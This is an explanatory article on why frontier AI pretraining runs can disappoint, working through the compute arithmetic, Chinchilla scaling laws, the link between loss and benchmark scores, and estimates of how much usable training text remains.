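# Why frontier AI models can disappoint: data, infrastructure and the economics of very large pretraining runs

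## What a large pretraining run is and what it is expected to deliver

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, a very long computation in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words. AI companies have spent years making these runs bigger because bigger runs have usually produced better models. But some of the biggest have disappointed. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest chat model to that date, which was "widely seen as disappointing", according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still training. By May it had delayed the release twice, first to June and then to "fall or later", according to Nusca's *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025).

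A company may spend much more on a model and get little for it for several reasons. Good text may be running out. The training systems may break, or go wrong in ways nobody notices. The money may be better spent elsewhere. Or people may have expected too much, which is hard to judge without knowing what a run consists of and what they had reason to expect from it.

### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are units somewhat shorter than a word. PYMNTS's *Meta Delays ‘Behemoth’ AI Model; Business Impact May Be Muted* equates a million tokens with about 750,000 words. A model uses billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to calculate a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. Pretraining sets these parameters by working through text one batch at a time. For each batch, the training program compares the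 model's predictions with the tokens that actually followed, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made those tokens more probable.

The results of pretraining are measured by the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens in a test text. A probability of 0.5 for the correct token contributes 0.69 to the average, a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.30, and certainty contributes nothing. Lower is better, but the loss on real text cannot fall to zero because the same words can be followed by different tokens, such as "trains" instead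 of "chocolate". Much of the discussion in 2026 uses perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), treats progress on this one number as the key to the whole course of AI. On that view, most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

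Losses from different companies are not directly comparable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that a different way of cutting text into tokens, or a different data set, gives a different score. The loss also covers only pretraining, and a freshly pretrained model is awkward to use because it continues whatever text it gets. Post-training, meaning everything done to the model afterwards, teaches it to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. According to Raschka, post-training lets the model access the knowledge it gained in pretraining.

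In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much post-training can add without any change in pretraining loss, using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose over time about half as fast as the scores of the best open models (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). That result may not carry over to the closed models of the leading companies, but it is a good reason to distinguish a model's loss from its usefulness.

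### How much arithmetic a run takes

The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and a short rule gives a good estimate. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The program then has to work backwards from the error. In the derivation that the Dwarkesh Podcast published, this backward pass costs twice as much as the forward one, because at every layer the program computes two sets of corrections: one for the layer's parameters, so that it can change them, and one for the layer's inputs, so that it can carry the correction back to the layer before. That adds 4 FLOP. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is

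training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, those used to process a given token.

Take a run that the open lab Marin started in August 2026 and documented in public. According to Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, the model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, and the plan is to train it on 18 trillion tokens. So:

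6 × (23 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Putting in all 535 billion parameters would overstate the work about 23 times.

The same rule gives the time a run needs. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which announced Behemoth, reports using about 32,000 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, at 390 trillion FLOP per second each, or roughly 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second in total. At this speed, the cluster would finish Marin's three-month run in a little over two days. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters, and the data mixture held more than 30 trillion tokens. One pass over 30 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 48 days without interruptions.

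Under this formula, a company with ten times the compute can train a model with ten times the parameters, use ten times the tokens, or raise both by a factor of about three. Unless it uses all the extra compute to add parameters, it needs more text than it used for its previous model.

### From small experiments to a released model

Engineers make most of the decisions before the big run starts. They train many small models to choose a recipe, which includes things such as the model's architecture, the method for updating its parameters and the schedule for how large those updates should be. They also choose the data mixture, or how much code, scientific text, web text and other material to include. The choice of data may matter more than the choice of recipe. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired public recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public data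 sets from the same years and trained models on the combinations. Over the period, better data cut the compute needed for a given level of ability 12-fold, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. However, their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about 250,000 times less than Marin's, so the ratio may not hold at full size.

Engineers also use the small runs to predict the large model's loss before paying to train it, by extrapolating from their losses. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted by Transformer, explains, "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". Marin has trained models both with and without this step. Hall recalls launching an earlier 32-billion-parameter model with guessed settings. Its loss was unstable, and the team had to change the architecture partway through to finish the run. For a later model, the team registered a prediction of the final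 loss in advance, and the actual loss was within 1% of it.

The long run then begins, usually on one cluster. The chips have to combine their corrections after every batch, and spreading the work over distant data centres makes that less efficient. According to leaked data cited by Transformer, GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Newer chips shorten the run. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for a 2026 Microsoft model. Hardware fails during any run this long, and the job restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its full state.

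After pretraining, the company post-trains the resulting base model. Meta describes a typical sequence for the Llama 4 family. A "mid-training" stage on specialised data increased how much text the models could take in at once. Next came fine-tuning on example answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and is rewarded for its successes, and finally a light round of training on preferences between answers. Meta changed this process for Behemoth, the largest model. It threw out 95% of the fine-tuning examples, compared with about half for the smaller models, and rebuilt its reinforcement learning system.

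According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until the autumn of 2024, when new methods for teaching models to reason made it worthwhile to use far more compute for post-training.

The last step is testing and release. OpenAI ran a set of safety tests on GPT-4.5. It then released the model first to developers and subscribers on its most expensive individual plan, then to other customers over the next two weeks (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑4.5*, 2025). A company can also keep a large model in-house and use it as a teacher for smaller ones, as Meta did with Behemoth.

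The final run is only a modest part of the total cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, and uses $200 million as an illustrative figure for pretraining GPT-4.5. Both numbers are rough, but the gap between them would still be wide if they were off by a good deal. A lab can therefore have spent much more on a disappointing model than the cost of its training run.

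### Where the expectation of a leap came from

People based their expectations of new GPT models on OpenAI's version numbers. Epoch AI says the company historically used around 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation. According to Transformer, another step of that size for GPT-5 would have meant 10^27 FLOP, a million times GPT-2's training run. Dividing by 100 for each earlier generation puts GPT-4 near 10^25, GPT-3 near 10^23 and GPT-2 near 10^21. By the 6ND rule, a hundredfold step could mean ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. A name like "4.5" suggests half a step, which is a tenfold increase in compute.

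Companies encouraged the idea that each increase in scale would bring new capabilities. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4.5 announcement, "With every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities." The press sometimes went further. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) said that, under scaling laws, improvement was "directly proportional" to the increase in model size, data and computing power. The actual laws are formulas for the loss and predict much smaller gains, but a reader of the business press in early 2025 could reasonably have expected ten times the compute to make a model ten times better.

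The steps were also becoming hard to sustain. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that it was unrealistic for a company to expand its computing capacity tenfold each year, as a hundredfold larger model every two years would require. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. Epoch AI judges that it very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Since then, the number in a model's name has been a poor guide to the size of its training run.

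### Three meanings of "disappoint"

People who call a model disappointing may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The model may be worse than the scaling law predicted, meaning that its final loss is higher than the loss engineers extrapolated from small runs. This comparison is the cleanest, but it is also the one outsiders can make least often, because companies seldom publish either number. Marin is an exception because it posts its predictions before training.

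A model can also disappoint by comparing badly, on benchmarks or price, with a rival or with a cheaper method of getting the same result. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, GPT-4.5 scored 38.0% by OpenAI's own figures. That beat the older GPT-4o (30.7%) but fell far behind o3-mini (61.0%), a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason. Kahn reported that GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o. Even a training run that went well can look expensive long afterwards, once a more efficient method appears. In September 2026, the start-up Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, on prediction loss with about one-fiftieth of the compute (*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, 2026).

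Finally, the model may be worse than the public was led to expect. Those expectations depend on names, announcements, leaks and the last model people remember. Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that the company had originally meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5. People had been waiting nearly two years for GPT-4's successor when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to lower expectations on launch day by warning that the model "won't crush benchmarks".

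A training run can perform as predicted and promised but still fail commercially. In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model with ten times the compute of its last one. It predicted a loss of 1.80 from small runs, and the final loss is 1.80. It told customers to expect a modest gain on a coding test, from 40% to about 50%, and the model scores 51%. But hardly anyone will buy the model, because a month earlier a competitor released one that scores 60% with a tenth as much pretraining and much more post-training.

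Now suppose that the competitor doesn't exist, but a small bug during training left the loss at 1.84. The model still scores 51%, which meets the promise to customers because that promise had some slack, and it leads the market. Everyone is pleased except a few engineers who know that the bug wasted part of the budget.

If a model's loss is higher than predicted, that points to a problem with the data or the training system. If a cheaper method does better, that points to a problem with how the company divided its spending. If neither is true but the public is still disappointed, the disappointment may not need a technical explanation.

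Reports on real runs rarely make clear whether a run missed its prediction or disappointed for another reason. Kahn's account of GPT-4.5 describes rivals' scores and unmet hopes but gives no figure for the loss. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4.5 sits close to GPT-5.5, a much newer model, on OpenAI's later chart of pretraining losses. That is evidence against the idea that the pretraining failed, but it does not prove that the run met its prediction. For Behemoth, Nusca wrote that engineers "struggled to substantially improve its capabilities", which could mean that the run missed its prediction, that a competitor was strong or that the company expected too much.

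## What scaling laws predict for a run ten times larger

Scaling laws are formulas that engineers fit to small training runs to forecast the results of a large one. Labs rarely publish theirs. The best-known public law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper usually called "Chinchilla" after the model it introduced. The law is dated, because data and training recipes have improved a lot since 2022, and it describes dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token, rather than mixtures of experts. But its constants are public, other researchers have corrected them, and they are good enough to show roughly how much a tenfold increase in compute should improve a model.

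### The formula

For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the predicted loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. Together they make up the reducible loss. To estimate the five constants, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They never ran out of fresh text, so the formula does not cover repeated data.

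Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants fitted the experiments badly. They recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the paper's charts, and fitted the formula again. Rounding had caused part of the trouble. Using 0.28 for β instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original fitting program had also stopped too early, as the Chinchilla team confirmed. The corrected formula is

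L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Because the exponents are small, lowering the loss takes large increases in parameters and data. Halving the parameter term takes 7.3 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 6.7 times as many tokens. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, halving the whole reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, and halving it again takes another factor of 49.

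For a fixed compute budget, a model with more parameters must be trained on fewer tokens. The compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens is the one that gives the lowest loss. OpenAI researchers had earlier favoured size, recommending that with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

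That is 20 tokens per parameter. The corrected formula also puts the optimum near 20, whereas the original constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and found that the advice held up. But the ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Companies often train a smaller model on far more tokens because it is cheaper to run.

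### Ten times the compute, worked through

A first run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would use a bit less than half the compute needed for one pass over Behemoth's 30 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP, so this budget would train about 408 billion parameters on 8.2 trillion tokens.

The loss is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. For this first run, the parameter term is 0.04413 nats and the data term is 0.03945, so the reducible loss is 0.0836. The total loss is 1.90, and no model can remove 1.82 of it.

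The table adds runs with ten and a hundred times the compute. The "balanced" runs keep 20 tokens per parameter. The "frozen" runs reuse the first run's token count and put all the extra compute into parameters.

| Run | Parameters (trillions) | Tokens (trillions) | Reducible loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.41 | 8.2 | 0.0836 | 1.901 |
| 10×, balanced | 1.29 | 25.8 | 0.0555 | 1.873 |
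| 10×, tokens frozen | 4.08 | 8.2 | 0.0593 | 1.876 |
| 100×, balanced | 4.08 | 81.6 | 0.0368 | 1.854 |
| 100×, tokens frozen | 40.8 | 8.2 | 0.0483 | 1.866 |

A company that uses ten times as much compute, and does everything right, gets a model whose loss is about 0.028 nats lower. That is a third of the reducible loss but only 1.5% of the total. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 14.9% to 15.4%, so a run that goes exactly to plan would still disappoint anyone expecting a model ten times better.

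The gain of 0.028 nats applies to every token, though. Over a document of 1,000 tokens it adds up to about 28 nats, so the larger model assigns the whole document a probability about 1.6 trillion times higher. Whether that is a large improvement depends on what the model is used for.

If the number of training tokens stays fixed, a run with ten times the compute still lowers the loss by 0.024 nats, or 86% of the gain from a balanced run. But the model has ten times the parameters instead of about three times, so every answer it gives will cost more. The shortage of tokens matters more at a hundred times the compute, where the fixed-token run keeps only three quarters of the balanced gain and the data term of 0.0394 nats makes up most of its reducible loss. Adding parameters can't bring the reducible loss below 0.0394 nats, but a balanced run would get below it at a little under 70 times the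 original compute.

### How far to trust the numbers

All of these figures extrapolate a long way. The first run has 25 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit, and nearly 7,000 times the compute of the largest budget at which Hoffmann and colleagues compared model sizes. With their original unrounded constants, the predicted gain from ten times the compute in the same example is 0.039 nats instead of 0.028, and the frozen run keeps only 65% of it instead of 86%, even though both fits use largely the same experiments. The predicted gain is small with either set of constants, but the claim that a data shortage hardly matters at ten times the compute is much less certain.

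The shape of the formula is also open to question. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer one on the same collections of training runs. On one collection, the two had similar errors for the most distant runs when fitted to the full collection. When they were fitted to only a restricted part of it, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large.

A lab can fit a formula to its own recipe instead of relying on constants from 2022, as Marin did. According to marin-community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin registered a forecast for a run of 10^23 FLOP in advance, using 300 times less compute than the run itself, and the final loss came within 0.2% of the forecast. On a total loss of 1.9, that would be an error of 0.004 nats, about a seventh of the gain in the worked example. A lab that forecasts this well can tell from the final loss whether a tenfold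 run lowered the loss as much as expected.

A large run can miss its target because the forecast was too optimistic, even if nothing is wrong with the run itself. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of only 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how thoroughly they tuned the training settings. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could see no scaling law. One appeared at 64 combinations and became accurate at 256. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than larger ones, so poor tuning tends to make the smallest models look worse than they should. This makes the curve look steeper and the forecast for the large run too optimistic.

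### From loss to benchmark scores

Customers judge a model by what it can do, usually measured by benchmark scores, rather than by its loss. Gopher and Chinchilla show that a small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in scores. By the corrected formula, their losses differ by 0.026 nats, slightly less than the improvement predicted above for a run ten times larger. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. The same difference in loss might barely have changed the score on another benchmark, or on MMLU from a different starting point.

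Benchmark scores are hard to predict from training compute partly because of how the tests are scored. To mark a multiple-choice question, a typical test program takes the probability that the model gives to each listed option, discards all other possible continuations, rescales the remaining probabilities and checks whether the correct option ranks highest. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely the score on each question rose with training compute at each stage of this calculation, for five families of open models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a benchmark of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer, but for only about 40% after rescaling among the listed options.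 Marking each answer simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

A model's score on a multiple-choice question also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 3%, while the probability of a tempting wrong answer rises from 2.5% to 3.5%. The model is better at predicting the correct answer but still gets no point. If the wrong answer had risen only to 2.9%, the model would have gained the whole point. The pretraining loss contains very little information about which of these will happen.

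Pass-or-fail scoring can hide gradual improvement. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a long calculation with one mistake usually ends in a wrong answer. In Marin's suite of models, the probabilities of correct answers improved smoothly with compute, but accuracy stayed near chance below roughly 10^21 FLOP, so someone looking only at accuracy would have thought the extra compute had no effect.

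What a particular model learns also depends partly on luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained copies of the same small models from different random starting points. On some tasks, the results fell into two groups, with some copies succeeding and others failing, and the share that succeeded changed gradually with size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studies the process during training, using ten sets of checkpoints at each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters. The abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned particular patterns for relating one token to another. Success becomes more likely with size, so luck may matter less for common skills in very large models. But a company usually trains its largest model only once, so it cannot check what another starting point would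 have given.

The average loss is a poor guide to how well a model does on tasks that pretraining text barely covers. Suppose that one token in 10,000 of the test text concerns competition mathematics. A model could improve by a full nat on those tokens, an enormous change, and the average loss would fall by only 0.0001 nats. The model could also gain the whole 0.028 nats on news, recipes and forum posts and be no better at mathematics.

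Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, found evidence that averaging loses useful information. They trained a small neural network to forecast a model's scores on 66 tasks from its early scores and its probabilities for individual tokens. The forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method, a curve that converts average loss to accuracy, was off by 3.56 points, even though they gave it the true future loss. On eight of the ten benchmarks for which they list results, a version of the network that got the average probability did worse than one that got no probabilities at all.

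### How predictable are the scores?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks of an earlier study that had reported good predictability. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

The researchers compared models trained on two web collections. Which collection seemed better for CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, depended on whether they measured the loss on web pages or on computer code. The experimental set-up could also change the shape of a trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in one group's experiments but went up and down in another's, which used different models and a version of the test with fewer answer choices.

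An Apple team came to a much more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss altogether and predicted accuracy from compute. With Q for accuracy and C for compute, their formula is

−log Q = A/C^α,

where A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. The curve is S-shaped, so the same multiplication of compute brings a lot in the middle and little at either end. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller budgets and predicted twelve benchmarks at up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was two percentage points. The worst case was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 5.6 points.

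These results are compatible. The Apple team used one recipe and a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, and left out scores less than five points above chance when fitting the curves. A company planning its next model can often meet the first two conditions, but if its smaller models don't have a skill yet, their scores on it will be too close to chance for this method to use. People hope for a leap in exactly these skills. An error of two points also matters when the whole expected gain may be five.

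Researchers also disagree about whether two models with the same loss have the same abilities. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of data, fell on a single curve relating validation loss to benchmark results. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on general web text. The rank correlation with the models' scores on hard mathematics, science and programming tests was only 0.36, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

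The 2026 work by Lourie and colleagues suggests a likely explanation, based on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal ability as long as their pretraining data is the same. The 18 models came from different developers, with different data and different post-training, so loss on web text was unlikely to rank them correctly. Loss should be a much better guide when a company compares a new model with its own previous one. But a balanced tenfold run needs about three times as many tokens. If the company has to find them in other kinds of text, the pretraining data is no longer the same, and its loss forecast may be right while its benchmark forecast is wrong.

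Measures closer to the task give better predictions. Patel and colleagues ran written solutions to the test problems through each model and recorded, for example, how often the next token of the solution was among the model's top guesses. Combining such measures raised the rank correlation to 0.81. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still give high probability to the crucial steps when shown them, so these measures can reveal progress before the score improves. In a separate test, the method forecast accuracy across an 18-fold increase in training compute with about half the error of forecasts based on loss or compute.

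The results above concern either models before post-training or individual finished models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score is attainable after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected results for about 7,000 versions of open models and estimated the score that only the top 2% exceeded at each level of compute. An S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute fit this score well on all six benchmarks. At 10^24 FLOP, the score was 83% for following instructions, 56% for a broad knowledge test and 54% for difficult mathematics problems.

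On four of the benchmarks, a boundary fitted to older models still held for newer ones to within two percentage points of coverage. In mathematics the boundary kept moving up, so newer models scored higher with the same pretraining compute. Base models with more compute also sometimes scored lower than those with less, while the best post-trained results rose much more steadily. A low first score from a large new base model is therefore weak evidence that the pretraining failed. On mathematics and instruction following, base models generally scored well below what they could reach after post-training. On knowledge tests they were already close to the boundary, so a low score there would be more worrying.

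### Do diminishing returns in loss mean diminishing returns in usefulness?

By the corrected formula, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.028 nats and the second by only 0.019. Many people conclude that each increase must also add less to what the model is good for. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that this gets long tasks wrong. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, its steps are independent and it never repairs a mistake, it finishes t steps with probability p^t. The longest task that it can finish with probability s is then

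H = ln(s)/ln(p).

With s at one half, a model that gets 99% of steps right can complete about 69 steps. At 99.5% it can complete 138, and at 99.9%, 693. The three models would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

This is a good argument against reading too much into short tests, but it doesn't make scaling cheap. When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete. Suppose, generously, that the error rate fell in proportion to the reducible loss. Ten times the compute would then let the model complete tasks about 1.5 times as long, and each further tenfold increase would multiply that length by about 1.5 again. At that rate, completing tasks ten times as long would take about 400,000 times the compute. Nobody has shown that errors follow the reducible loss this way. The case for larger runs is much stronger if errors fall faster, and weaker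 if they fall more slowly.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the idea directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. This requires no knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns. A one-step benchmark would not have shown most of the benefit of size. The experiment covered only two model families, with at most four sizes each. Even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

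The steps also turned out not to be independent. Models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Making the models larger did not fix this, but training them to reason before answering did. DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, failed at four steps in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. Reliability does matter more on long tasks, but here post-training improved it far more than increasing model size did across the range tested.

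Merali has measured usefulness more directly, by having people work with models of different sizes. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or with none. Ten times the training compute made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. In a second paper with the same main title, Merali (2025) repeated the experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Ten times the compute reduced the time they took by 6.3%.

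These gains could be worth a lot to a large employer, but few people would notice a 6% saving on a 26-minute task. In the second trial, the quality of the models' own work rose with compute, while the quality of what people produced with their help stayed flat. Merali interprets this to mean that people stop at a standard they consider good enough. If so, a larger model can be better without its users getting better results. But the participants used a simple chat window with few tools, which gave the models little chance to carry out long tasks on their own, the kind of work where Sinha and colleagues expect scale to help most.

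## Estimates of how much usable text exists

A balanced tenfold run needs about three times as many tokens as the run before it, so companies can keep making such runs only while they can find enough text. The most cited estimate of the total supply comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, a study by the research group Epoch AI. They estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and gave an 80% chance that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

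### From web pages to usable tokens

Villalobos and colleagues first estimated the number of pages in Google's index from search results. They took 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web text, and looked up how many results Google reported for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, for example, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, but the estimates varied widely from word to word, and the 95% interval runs from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

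For the length of a page they used Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, where the average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Their simulation, which draws each quantity from its whole range of uncertainty, gives 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, with 75 billion unique addresses, holds about 130 trillion. The difference matters because no rival can download Google's index, so a company that wants those pages has to crawl them itself.

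The estimate is weakest in its handling of duplicates, because the formula counts unique pages but doesn't adjust for text that recurs on different pages. According to Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there, in the limit?* (2024), FineWeb, a popular filtered collection of English web text, has 15 trillion tokens, and removing every duplicate would leave only 3 to 4 trillion. Some of that repetition comes from Common Crawl visiting the same page many times, which a count of unique pages already excludes. It is therefore unclear how much of the 510 trillion is duplicate text.

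Quality also limits how much text is usable. Villalobos and colleagues believe that companies can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without making the model much worse. The low end comes from an experiment in which a model did best on a tenth of the original crawl. Of 510 trillion tokens, that leaves 51 to 204 trillion.

The last adjustment increases the estimate, because a model can learn from the same text more than once, though each repetition helps less. Villalobos and colleagues account for this by multiplying the stock by up to five. If companies keep a fifth of the text and repetition triples its value, 510 trillion tokens become 306 trillion, close to the headline figure of 300 trillion. Under those assumptions, only about 100 trillion of the 300 trillion tokens are distinct.

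The blog Educating Silicon reached a similar estimate by adding up individual sources, putting the upper limit for public text in all languages at 100 to 200 trillion tokens. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the largest item, web text missing from Common Crawl, is a guess that the blog says is based on "extremely crude reasoning".

### The exhaustion date keeps moving

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), an earlier and much more pessimistic forecast by mostly the same people, projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. They assumed that about half of all high-quality text came from curated sources such as books and papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated text, which raised the estimate of the high-quality stock fivefold. Experiments also showed that training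 on the same text repeatedly did little harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

The 2024 forecast combined two projections of demand. One extended the historical growth in dataset sizes, about 2.4-fold a year. The other projected training compute and assumed 20 tokens per parameter. The median date for a training run that would use all the available text was 2028, and that run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Companies that train smaller models on more text would reach that point sooner, by 2027 with five times as many tokens per parameter and by 2025 with a hundred times as many.

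Epoch AI moved the date slightly earlier in 2025. In *AI in 2030*, the organization considers it plausible that general-purpose public text will run out before 2027, but expects images, video and synthetic data (text that models write) to keep data overall from running out by 2030. The ten latest items on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, dated April to November 2026, include no newer estimate of the stock. The 2026 AI Index, Stanford's annual survey of the field, still cites the 2026–2032 window, according to Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter*.

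### How many tenfold runs are left

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Epoch AI's table of dataset sizes, which runs to August 2025, lists 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 30 trillion for the Llama 4 models. It also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-120b, but Epoch appears to have inferred that figure from the model's estimated compute rather than taken it from OpenAI. In 2026, DeepSeek reported more than 32 trillion for V4 Pro.

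These figures have hardly grown since early 2025. Had the 2.4-fold annual growth continued from Llama 3, the largest run would now use about 150 trillion tokens. But the companies with the largest runs don't publish their token counts, and the best one can do is work backwards from compute. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest compute estimate in Epoch AI's database, about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, as Our World in Data reported in December 2026. At 20 tokens per parameter, that implies

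√(20 × 9.4 × 10^26 ÷ 6) ≈ 56 trillion tokens.

This estimate could be far too high or far too low. Any compute that OpenAI spent on post-training would lower it. But DeepSeek trained V4 Pro, a mixture of experts, on about 650 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, using Astra's compute would take 320 trillion tokens, more than Epoch AI's estimate of the total stock.

Each balanced run with ten times the compute of the last multiplies the tokens by √10, so the number of such runs left is 2 × log₁₀(stock ÷ tokens in the latest run). The columns below use the low end, middle and high end of the 2024 estimate.

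| Starting point | 100 trillion | 300 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (15 trillion) | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 (36 trillion) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (56 trillion, inferred) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

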